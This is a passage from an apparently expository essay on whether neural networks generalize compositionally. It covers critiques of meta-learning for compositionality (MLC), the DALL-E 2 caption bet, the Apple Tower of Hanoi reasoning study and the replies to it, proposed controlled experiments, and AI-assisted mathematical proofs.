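The transformer got none of these commands right. In about 80% of cases, it answered as if *g* were another *f*, which here would give yellow green blue red. It got every command with three *f*s right, so length was not the problem. Willkomm and colleagues also split the task in two. They asked for the inner part of the command alone, then for the outer step with the correct inner result already filled in. The transformer answered both questions correctly 98.8% of the time. One of Lake and Baroni's original networks showed the same pattern. This is close to what Fodor and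 Pylyshyn meant by a punctate mind, since the network can do each part of the task but not the whole task.

The evidence has two gaps. Willkomm and colleagues trained each of their own networks only once, so the exact scores might change with another random seed, although the released networks had similar weaknesses. Also, nobody has yet tested people on the new commands. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not fail as the network did. That is easy to believe for a rule with four copies, but less obvious for seven-word commands in an invented language with an unfamiliar rule about grouping.

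### What follows for other networks

Lake and Baroni showed that an ordinary network can infer a new rule from a few examples and apply it to a word seen only in isolation. This does not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, because they had not claimed it was impossible.

MLC could still contribute to an answer. Lake and Baroni suggested that children might become systematic through the many tasks they practise early in life. If nearly every learner with such experience became systematic, that would help explain why punctate minds are missing without assuming a classical architecture. The experiments do not yet support this. The people in the study had not practised on 100,000 miniature languages, and the network's skill did not extend beyond its one type of task. It cannot read words outside its small vocabulary, so it could not attempt an English sentence. Most importantly, the failures on familiar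 rules and short commands suggest that the method does not reliably produce systematic networks even for the languages it was designed around.

Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude more broadly that current networks with generic architectures "neither produce systematic behavior" nor explain systematicity. This goes beyond what their experiments show. The failures of Lake and Baroni's network are strong evidence that it does not behave systematically. But on the critics' own reading of the 1988 argument, the charge about explanation does not depend on the experiments. Even if the network had answered all 100 queries correctly, they would still have said that Lake and Baroni had not explained why minds are systematic.

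They are much weaker evidence about networks in general. All three critiques concern small networks trained on the same kind of episodes, often the same released networks, and two come largely from one research group. A single cause, such as the narrow range of rules in training, could explain many of the failures. Making the transformer wider than Lake and Baroni's added only about two percentage points on the standard test, so size alone may not help. But Willkomm and colleagues did not repeat the test with *f* and *g* on networks trained on more varied languages, and they name this as the next experiment.

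Mondorf and colleagues, whom they cite, used a similar method to train a network on visual puzzles. The network solved 87% of three-step problems if its training included examples of two steps combined, and 21% if it did not. A defender can take this as a sign that better training would fix the failure. Willkomm and colleagues expect that each addition to the training would only teach the network one more pattern. Deciding between these views would require training a network on some combinations and testing it on others that are clearly more complex.

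The failure also depends on the network having to answer in one go. In the test with *f* and *g*, it could nearly always solve the inner part and then the outer step, so a procedure that fed the first answer back to it should solve nearly all the commands. Someone would have to supply that procedure, as Zhou and colleagues did for SCAN, or the network would have to learn it. Woydt and colleagues, who are among the critics, also call the one-shot answer a major shortcoming of MLC. They argue that a network needs to check and correct the rules it has inferred, and they see important progress in language models trained to reason before they answer. A conclusion about all current networks would therefore have to cover models that work in steps, which none of these experiments tested.

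### Symbols as a description of the task

Griffiths and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They think modern networks have undermined the inference from systematic behavior to a mind that works with symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn supported that inference by saying that there seemed to be no other explanation. Networks that combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples now provide one. For instance, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated in one study had a grammatical structure that matched no sentence in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues add that large language models do not give the impression of the piecemeal mind that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn.

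Griffiths and colleagues still see a use for symbols. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses to solve it. For example, one can explain a bird's flight by the general principles of lift or by its feathers and muscles. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that grammars and logic describe the problem that minds have to solve, while networks give an increasingly complete account of the procedure. People and networks would then both match the symbolic ideal closely but imperfectly. For instance, both are worse at judging whether an argument is logically valid when its conclusion conflicts with knowledge about the world.

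This view fits the mixed results for MLC better than either verdict on the 1988 challenge. A network that approximates a grammar should succeed on most queries but fail on some that would be no harder for a true rule-follower. Although Lake helped to write both, this view is also more cautious than the 2023 claim because it allows for a remaining gap between networks and people.

But it leaves part of the challenge open. Griffiths and colleagues point out that the networks with these abilities learned from language, computer code and other material that symbolic systems had generated. The systematic structure of that material may explain why the networks are systematic, but not how the systems that produced it became so. Fodor and Pylyshyn also believed that animals without any language are systematic. Networks trained on amounts and kinds of experience closer to a child's do not yet have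 strong symbolic abilities. Griffiths and colleagues therefore want researchers to find out whether extensive training on symbolic material is necessary, or whether a network could become systematic through experience more like a child's.

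## Failures of large models on image prompts in 2022 and puzzles in 2025

Most of the failures described so far came from small networks that researchers had trained themselves. In the 2020s critics could also test large commercial models, and they often interpreted the failures as the same defect in a new system. Two cases led to long public arguments. In 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 drew the right objects but mixed up their properties and positions. In 2025 language models that reason before answering failed on larger versions of a children's puzzle.

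### Right objects, wrong relations

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, draws pictures from a written caption. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) gave the model 14 captions they expected to be hard and examined ten pictures for each. Five of the captions produced at least one completely correct picture, but none produced ten.

DALL-E 2 almost always drew every object when a caption named two or three. Properties in the caption usually appeared somewhere in the picture, though sometimes on the wrong object. Relations between objects were harder. One caption described a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope, the donkey with its mouth, while a cat jumped over the rope. Every picture contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and some creature with many legs, but none got more than one of the relations right. The difficulty resembles that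 of telling "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", which have the same parts in different roles.

Other failures had little to do with combining parts. When asked for an old man talking to his parents, DALL-E 2 never drew two people older than the man. When the prompt was for an oil painting of a couple caught in the rain without umbrellas, half of its images included an umbrella.

Marcus and colleagues called their conclusions tentative. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so they could not tell which captions were new to the model. They also pointed out that the right measure depends on the use. An illustrator can pick the best of ten pictures, but a safety-critical system has to be right every time. A model that gets a caption right one time in ten has a 65% chance of giving the illustrator at least one correct picture in ten tries, while a model that gets it right nine times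 in ten has only a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

### A bet on five captions

The blogger Scott Alexander expected slightly better models to fix most of these problems. In *My Bet* (2022), he based this prediction on what had happened to Marcus's earlier examples of language model mistakes. Marcus had concluded from GPT-2's mistakes that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches". Alexander gave nine of the failed prompts to a later version of GPT-3, which got at least five right. He also tried a similar new example each time, to check that OpenAI had not just trained the model on Marcus's examples.

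The same model also got four of six prompts right that the first GPT-3 had failed. But Marcus's collaborator Ernest Davis then ran the full set those six came from and found a much smaller improvement. As Marcus reported in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Alexander had retested only the old model's failures, so he could not have noticed any prompts that the old model got right and the new one failed.

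A reader called Vitor thought that drawing such scenes correctly would require an internal model of the world, and bet Alexander $100 that image generators would still fail in June 2025. They agreed on five captions:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven holding a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
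- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space who is holding a fox that wears lipstick
- as pixel art, a farmer with a red basketball inside a cathedral

A model could make ten pictures for each caption. Alexander would win if, for at least three captions, at least one picture was right in every detail.

Only three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022) that Google's Imagen had passed on the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen refused to draw people, so robots stood in for them. Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI models, asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. They clearly accepted only the cat. They split evenly on the best llama picture, partly because some could not see a bell, and none of them thought that the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited. In *Now I Really Won That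 AI Bet* (2025), he gave the later scores:

| Date | Model | Captions passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 according to Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 according to Alexander |

The middle scores are rough, since *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five. The last result was much clearer, because GPT-4o got all five captions right on the first try. The writer Gwern, whom both sides had accepted as judge, agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander later thought that earlier models had got some captions right by coincidence.

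### What Marcus's reply predicts

Marcus had argued in 2022 that it mattered only whether failures of the same general kind kept occurring, not which specific examples failed. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), he accepted that Alexander had won but denied that GPT-4o had mastered how to combine parts. The five captions had been public for three years, and developers can train a model on any known example. He then asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row, and he found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour.

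Marcus was right that success on five published captions is weak evidence of a general ability. But testing the claim that the underlying problem remains requires a prediction that its opponents would not also make. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models, but that could also be true if models steadily improved. If a model gets 99% of captions right, someone who tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure, and a higher chance with harder captions. Marcus had offered a similar bet about GPT-4 in 2022, and Alexander declined it because he too expected Marcus to find many failures.

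A more informative test would use new captions with as many objects and relations as the published ones. If developers had only patched the published examples, a model should pass those but do about as badly on the new captions as DALL-E 2 did. If the model had become better at combining parts in general, it should do about equally well on both sets and start to fail only as captions grew longer or stranger.

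The little evidence from 2025 suggests general improvement. Marcus reported that GPT-4o was much better than DALL-E 2 and correctly drew a nightclub scene with a scientist holding a blue frisbee that had a red basketball on it. The mistakes he described in the first stage picture were in the number of parts: two arms instead of one, two heads instead of three, and one wheel instead of none. DALL-E 2 had often made a different mistake, giving a property to the wrong object.

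Alexander also found a caption that GPT-4o failed to draw correctly. It combined the fox with lipstick, the red basketball and the raven with a key, and added a newspaper with a headline. Most of these elements came from captions that GPT-4o had just passed, so the model could draw them separately. Alexander suspected a limit like that of human working memory. Marcus could answer that the model failed because the combination was new. Testing shorter captions that recombined the same elements would help decide between these two explanations.

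Image generators have improved again since then. In April 2026 Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle with a police car behind it. Marcus had used a horse riding an astronaut in 2022 as an example of what such systems get wrong. The picture shows that a current model can reverse a familiar relation in a crowded scene, but not how often the model fails, because people share the pictures they find striking.

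### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a different kind of failure in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working at length before they answer. The researchers used puzzles because they could make them larger without changing the rules.

The best known of these is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player must first move the upper *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest disc, then move the other *n* − 1 on top of it. If M(*n*) is the smallest number of moves, then

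M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1, and therefore M(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1.

The Tower of Hanoi takes 7 moves with three discs, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, but no single move is hard to find. Every other move shifts the smallest disc, always in the same direction around the pegs, and between those moves the rules allow only one move of any other disc.

The other puzzles were swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and taking pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. In the river puzzle, an actor may be with another actor's agent only if the first actor's own agent is there too. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. A single illegal move counted as failure, but the solution did not have to be the shortest. Each model made 25 attempts at each size.

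Ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both scored zero on large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reasoning model that the researchers studied most closely, solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five discs and almost never with eight. It also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

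Three further results seemed to rule out simple explanations. Models typically made their first wrong move around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten discs. As puzzles approached the size at which a model's performance collapsed, the model began to write less working, although it had plenty of room for more. Giving models the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities for such tasks, and suggested that current approaches might face "fundamental barriers".

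In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), Marcus wrote that the study "echoes and amplifies" the argument he had been making since 1998. The study is only loosely connected to that argument. His 1998 networks failed on inputs outside the training space because certain units had never been active in training. An eight-disc puzzle consists of familiar numbers, pegs and moves, so the weight formula does not predict that a model will fail on it. Marcus now makes a much broader claim, that networks become unreliable as problems depart from their training data.

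The river puzzle provides some evidence for the broader claim. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), a critical essay on the Apple study, reports that models did much better with three pairs when the puzzle had one of its usual names, such as "missionaries and cannibals", so memorized solutions seem to have mattered. But to explain the Tower of Hanoi results in the same way, Marcus would have to show that eight discs were much less familiar to the models than seven.

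### When a limit excuses a failure

The objections to the study concerned whether the models lacked competence or only performed badly under the conditions of the test. An outside limit can excuse a failure if it would also have stopped a system that had the ability. If so, failures should begin where the limit begins to matter, and should disappear when the limit is removed without supplying the skill being tested. Claiming that a model could have succeeded, without naming a change that would let it do so, does not excuse its failure, because the same claim could be made about any failure.

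Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, proposed several such excuses. One was the limit on output. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens. The researchers had allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64,000 tokens:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
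| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The limit fully explains the failures with 13 or more discs, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes from a revised version of their study. Marcus pointed out in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (2025) that models also failed with eight discs, which the limit does not explain. Lawsen conceded that models failed well before reaching the limit, but suggested that they stopped because they predicted the answer would be too long.

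*Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* supports this for larger puzzles. In a partial rerun with nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct method, and then listed wrong moves without working them out. This would explain why models wrote less as the puzzle grew, and may also explain why Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 discs than with ten. But the rerun found this behaviour only from nine discs upward, and the collapse had begun at eight. Explaining the eight-disc failures the same way would require showing that the model succeeds when told to continue, which Lawsen did not test.

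Lawsen objected that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, so no model could have produced a correct list of moves. The revised study also leaves out these cases. The failures with three pairs remain, since that version can be solved in 11 moves, too few for a limit on length to matter.

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* (2025), Marcus dismissed Lawsen's comment because it had begun as a joke and contained mathematical errors. Lawsen had credited an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing, and later corrected the estimate of how many tokens a solution needs. But how the comment came about doesn't affect whether a puzzle has a solution.

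### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They wrote it with very high accuracy, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to measure the accuracy precisely. Lawsen thought the models understood the method and had failed only at writing out thousands of moves.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are well known and probably occur in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding the puzzle. They compared this to a student using software to find an integral in a mathematics exam. Marcus made the same comparison and added that solving the puzzle with code was a victory for his own view, since code is symbolic.

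A correct program is good evidence that a model can state the rule, but weak evidence that it could have found the rule itself. Asking for a program that solves an unfamiliar puzzle would be a better test of that. Asking for a program also changes the task, because a computer then carries out the steps, which the models had failed to do.

The experiment in which the models received the method therefore matters more. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* argues that the models did not improve because they already knew the method for the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the method had not helped on the checkers puzzle either, which is less familiar. But the checkers method in their appendix is a general search procedure that tries possible moves in turn and backs up after a dead end. A model that followed it would have had to carry out a long search step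 by step, so the lack of improvement on checkers is weak evidence about whether models can follow a method that leads to the solution without search.

### Occasional slips or a missing skill

Perhaps the models knew what to do but occasionally slipped, as a person copying a long number might. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete 31 moves without error in 73% of attempts, but 255 moves in only 8%. An early first mistake doesn't count against this explanation, because at one slip per hundred moves, the first mistake tends to come early in any long solution.

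However, the collapse was steeper than a constant error rate per move would produce. According to Marcus, Claude solved fewer than 80% of seven-disc puzzles. If it solved 75%, then at the same error rate it should have solved about 56% of eight-disc puzzles, whose solutions are twice as long. It solved almost none. Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether the collapse came from the random choice that language models normally make among likely next tokens. With this randomness on, another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, solved 18.2% of eight-disc puzzles and collapsed at nine discs. When they turned it off, the model collapsed at eight.

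Longer answers might fail so abruptly partly because models become less accurate at each step as a task goes on. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes later experiments in which Sinha and colleagues gave language models a simple running sum, so that they had nothing to plan. Accuracy per step still fell, partly because a model's earlier mistakes led to further mistakes. That effect disappeared when the model could reason before answering, so it probably doesn't explain the failures of the reasoning models in the Apple study, though a decline in accuracy from other causes may have contributed.

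*LEAD* (2026) separates choosing the right move from updating the board correctly after it. In checkers, the reasoning model o4-mini mostly failed at updating the board, especially where it had to copy a long row of identical pieces. Transformers are known to have trouble with such copying, so this looks like a limit of performance. Giving each piece its own number would test this, because it would make copying easier without revealing any moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, where every disc already has a number, o4-mini mostly failed at choosing the right move, which is harder to explain as a slip in writing down a known solution.

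### Fair comparison with people

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that researchers who compare people with machines often mistake a difference in test conditions for a difference in ability. Firestone suggested giving machines the limits that people have, giving people the limits that machines have, or adapting the task to each. In one experiment, for example, people saw pictures that looked meaningless to them but that a network confidently labelled as everyday objects. When people had to choose from the network's labels, they often picked the same one as the network. Lampinen later applied the same idea by giving examples to both people and models when comparing them on nested sentences.

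Marcus wrote that a bright and patient seven-year-old can solve the Tower of Hanoi with practice. But a child with a real toy can see where every disc is, while the models had to write a complete list of moves and could keep track of the discs only through their own text. A fair comparison would give people a written description and paper, and ask them for all 255 moves of the eight-disc puzzle without an error. Marcus accepted that many people fail with eight discs, but replied that they fail for lack of memory, and that models with gigabytes of memory have no such excuse. However, those gigabytes mainly store what a model learned in training, and do not give it a reliable record of the current position.

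His better argument was that we build machines, such as calculators, to do what people cannot. Human failure is irrelevant to whether we can trust a model with a long calculation, so it is reasonable to demand that the model solve eight discs. But people's failures on the same task matter a great deal when we are judging whether the model lacks a general ability that people have. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* illustrates this with its own author, who would almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves and would write a program instead.

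Alexander had made a similar comparison in 2022, when he gave a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had used against GPT-3. The child got 73% right and the model 63%. One child is a tiny sample, but the result shows why a model's silly mistakes need a human baseline before they can count as evidence that it lacks an ability people have.

### Newer reasoning models

Stronger models have since solved some puzzles of this kind. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved block-rearranging puzzles. The model used its written working as a memory, following the blocks down each tower to find which had to move first. Its accuracy also stayed high when the researchers disguised the puzzle, which makes it less likely that the model was repeating memorized solutions.

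Later models still fail on long tasks. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two models on logic circuits. Without tools, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 solved ten of ten circuits at a depth of 15 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved six of ten, but both collapsed at depths of 127 or more. Being able to run code helped a great deal. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write programs that simulate chains of events in three-dimensional scenes. The scores of GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, fell to about a fifth of their starting level when a chain had 13 steps. They fell much less when the same model worked inside a coding agent, so the length at which a model starts to fail depends on how people set it up.

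## What test would settle the question

A correct answer to an unusual request is hard to interpret when the model was trained on much of the web. People outside the developer do not know which combinations were in the training data, so they cannot tell whether the model combined familiar parts or had been trained on that combination.

Even when the data is public, it can be hard to tell which combinations are missing from it. LAION-400M is a large public set of web images with captions. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) checked its captions for pairs of adjectives and nouns, and found that most possible pairs never occur. "Tiny seat" and "melted apple" are among the plausible pairs that are rare or missing. But the images could still include a melted apple captioned "dessert", which a search of the captions would miss.

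A thousand adjectives and ten thousand nouns make ten million descriptions, and linking two of these with one of a thousand verbs makes 10¹⁷ scenes, far more than any training set has sentences. A large model that usually handles requests for such scenes cannot have stored them all, so it must combine something. This does not show how well the model would do on combinations that were certainly new to it. To measure that, experimenters have to control the training data.

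### More examples or more combinations

An early attempt, *-CFQ* (Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues, 2020), used the database questions of CFQ. It trained transformers on between 10,000 and almost 900,000 questions, keeping the network size and number of training steps constant. On familiar combinations, the error rate stopped falling at about 100,000 to 300,000 questions. When the test combinations differed even moderately from those in training, errors were about ten times as common as on familiar ones, however large the training set. When they differed more, the error rate was still falling at the largest training sets.

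More data therefore helped with new combinations, but the experiment could not show why, because a larger sample of questions contains both more examples of each combination and more different combinations.

Uselis and colleagues separated these two effects. They trained image networks from scratch to name two properties of a picture, such as an object's color and its shape. Each property had *n* possible values, and each value appeared in training with only *k* values of the other property. In one experiment with *n* = 3 and *k* = 1, they quadrupled the number of training pictures, from 7,500 to 30,000 on two of the image sets. Accuracy on unseen pairs remained 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones.

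That result was close to inevitable. If every red object in training is a square and every square is red, the network cannot tell whether a label refers to color or to shape, and more pictures of red squares will not help. A second experiment is better evidence. The researchers kept the number of pictures constant while increasing the number of values and pairs, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose. This agrees with what Sethi and colleagues found for image generators. The share of the grid that appeared in training made a large difference:

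| Share of pairs in training | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | Over 90% on most image sets |

These figures show networks at their best, because Uselis and colleagues deliberately used the test scores to decide which stage of training to report.

### The share of combinations and their number

If networks always needed to train on three-quarters of all combinations, they could never learn to combine words in general, because no training set covers three-quarters of what people can describe. But Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that the necessary share can be much smaller. They trained plain feedforward networks on artificial tasks, each combining a few modules from a fixed set. Each module was a table of weights, and the sum of the chosen tables determined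 the correct output for every input. They counted a network as successful if its R² was above 0.95, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

The number of tasks needed in training grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks did better, even though they could memorize more. With 16 modules and three per task, networks scored 1.00 on held-out tasks when given a list of the modules in use, and 0.97 when they had to infer the task from examples. Each figure is an average of only three training runs.

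Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a feedforward network can solve all such tasks with a number of units that grows in proportion to the number of modules. Memorizing every task would take exponentially more units. The proof only covers what a network can represent, and it is still an open question whether gradient descent is guaranteed to find the compact solution.

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) suggests that the number of word combinations used in training matters, even when they make up the same share of all possible combinations. Robots learned to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, always training on a third of the possible commands. With 180 possible commands, they trained on 60 and carried out 85.1% of the unfamiliar ones. With 48, they trained on 16 and carried out only 29% of the unfamiliar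 ones.

The result also depends on which combinations are left out of training. Redhardt and colleagues showed that their networks fail if some group of modules never appears with the others in training. No learner could be sure of succeeding in that case, because several sets of rules fit the training data exactly. The "jump" test in SCAN and the experiment in which each color had a single shape both have this flaw. Scores also fell when some modules appeared very rarely, but not when a few appeared very often.

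Some controlled experiments still end in near-total failure. In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) trained networks with about a million parameters to transform objects on a grid, for example by moving them up or rotating them. The training data included single transformations and some pairs. The best network got 81% of new examples right when the transformations were familiar, but only 0.1% when it had to apply an unseen pair. Longer training and more examples did not help, and larger networks helped little. These results fit the finding that quantity alone is not enough, but they leave open whether training on more kinds of pairs would have helped. The network had also not fully mastered the pairs it was trained on, so its failure on new ones is less informative.

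### A grid of 400 combinations

A better test would vary these factors one at a time, in a setting where both sides had agreed on what would count as success. Suppose an experimenter invents 20 verbs and 20 adverbs. Each verb stands for one action, and each adverb for a pattern, such as "do it twice" or "do it, turn left, do it again". Every command starts with the number of the robot that should carry it out, and the network must copy this number into its answer, so the same verb and adverb can appear together in thousands of different examples.

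The 20 × 20 grid has 400 combinations. The experimenter holds out 100 of them, five for each verb and five for each adverb, which leaves 300 for training. The experimenter uses 20 of the 100 only to choose settings and decide when to stop training, because Csordás and colleagues showed that familiar combinations are misleading for that purpose. The other 80 provide the final score.

| What varies | Combinations in training | Examples of each | Parameters |
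|---|---|---|---|
| Examples per combination | 100 | 30, 300 or 3,000 | 10 million |
| Number of combinations | 40, 100, 200 or 300 | 750, 300, 150 or 100 | 10 million |
| Size of the network | 100 | 300 | 1, 10 or 100 million |
| All at their highest | 300 | 3,000 | 100 million |

In the second row, the total is always 30,000 examples, so any improvement must come from variety. Forty combinations is close to the minimum for a fair test. Each combination links two words, so it takes at least 39 to connect all 40 words, and with fewer, some words would not be linked to the rest even indirectly. The last row is included because the factors may work only together, for instance if a large network needs many combinations before its size helps.

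The effect of size is hard to predict from past work. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), Qiu and colleagues found in 2022 that, after fine-tuning, larger pretrained models did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, or even did worse. Larger models did better when they learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

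The table has nine conditions, and each needs many training runs. If only one run in ten would succeed, ten runs have a 35% chance of including no successes, while 30 runs have a 4% chance. Thirty runs per condition makes 270 for each architecture, which is feasible for networks this small. Every run should use new starting weights, a new choice of held-out combinations and a new assignment of meanings to words, so that the 30 results are independent.

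People have to take the test too. They could learn the words over several days and keep written notes, so that it does not become a memory test. Their results would show whether people infer the intended patterns and what score is reasonable to demand. Test designers are poor judges of both. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), the Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues wrote 315 questions that they considered easy for anyone, but people answered only 80.3% correctly. On a fifth of the questions, at least two of the four people who tried them gave a wrong answer. The researchers dropped many more questions after a later check, partly because of ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers.

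The experimenter should publish the thresholds before training any network. A run could count as valid if the network gets at least 99% of new examples of the combinations it was trained on right. A valid run could pass if the network also gets at least 95% of the held-out combinations right (76 of 80). A combination counts as right only if the network answers correctly for four different robot numbers. If typical people score below 95%, the experimenter should lower the pass threshold to match before the first run.

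### Results that would count against each side

| Result | Claim it counts against |
|---|---|
| One run passes, and a second laboratory repeats the success | No conventional network can learn to handle new combinations |
| People pass, but no run does in any condition | Ordinary networks learn to combine once they have enough data |
| More examples of the same 100 combinations are enough | Networks need more varied combinations |
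| Runs pass with 40 combinations | Networks succeed only when training nearly fills the grid |
| People pass with 40 combinations and networks only with 300 | These networks learn to combine as people do |

A network that had only memorized its training data could hardly pass by luck, because it would have to guess whole sequences of actions. The second laboratory is therefore needed only to rule out an error in the setup. If all 30 runs fail in the most favorable condition, the true success rate is probably below 10%. That would refute the prediction that most networks would pass, but only for the architectures tested.

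If commands behave like the pictures that Uselis and colleagues used, networks should start to pass when trained on between 200 and 300 combinations, and adding more examples of the same 100 combinations should make little difference. A critic who predicts failure even with 300 combinations and a defender who predicts success with 40 would both be making risky predictions, unlike someone who predicts only that some errors will remain.

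### Rules invented after training

The grid tests networks trained from scratch, so it cannot be run in this form on a commercial model, whose developer has already chosen the training data. An outsider can still generate new words and rules after the model's release, explain them in the prompt, and ask for combinations that the prompt does not contain. A random generator should choose the rules, because rules that a person makes up are likely to resemble published puzzles. The test also has to stay private. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their final 544 questions and kept the rest secret so that developers could not train on them.

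The sound and spelling of an invented word influence how people interpret it, but *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports that language models show little of this sensitivity. People and models could therefore score differently for reasons unrelated to combining parts, so each person and each model should receive a different random pairing of words and meanings. Researchers should also ask each question several times, because a model's answers can vary. In the same study, models answered a two-choice question about each invented word three times. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times for only about a third of the words, compared with the quarter expected from coin tosses.

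Another control is to give the model the same rules with ordinary English words. If it succeeds with those but fails with invented words, it may only have trouble reading strange words. It should also have to use each invented word by itself before combining them.

Even a careful test of this kind answers a narrower question than the grid does. The model has almost certainly seen many descriptions of repetition, so a new word for "do it twice" does not make the operation new. Success would show that the model can apply known operations to new material, as adults do when they understand "dax twice", but not how much experience it needed to learn those operations.

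### New mathematics

A proof of an open conjecture also avoids the problem of unknown training data, because the data cannot have contained the proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library expressed "full confidence" in the proof a day later, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

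*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites number theorist Filippo Nuccio's observation that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The argument is therefore a new combination of familiar parts on an enormous scale, but it is uncertain how much of the combining Claude did. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which Alpöge guided the search to a setting where two ideas might work together and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

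OpenAI's release of 377 mathematical results in October is better evidence about a model working alone, because most of them came from a single prompt. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objected that OpenAI had not disclosed the procedure, the architecture, the training data or the failure rate. He also could not tell whether the model had written each proof in one go and Lean had checked it afterwards, or whether the model had used Lean's feedback to revise its attempts. He thought the system might be a real step toward general intelligence, or only a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where a computer can check the answers.

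How much each of these gaps matters depends on the claim in dispute. Anyone who wants to rely on a model's unchecked answers needs to know its failure rate, for example. The rate matters much less to the claim that a model cannot produce new combinations at all, because a single correct proof refutes that claim. A model that finds a proof in one attempt out of 1,000 has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 attempts, and Lean can discard the incorrect attempts.

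Lean, a proof checker, can reject a wrong step, but it cannot supply the idea for a long proof, and random text would never pass its checks, so the model must have contributed a great deal. But a model that checks every attempt with Lean needs less skill than one that gets the proof right unaided, and the published results do not show how much less.

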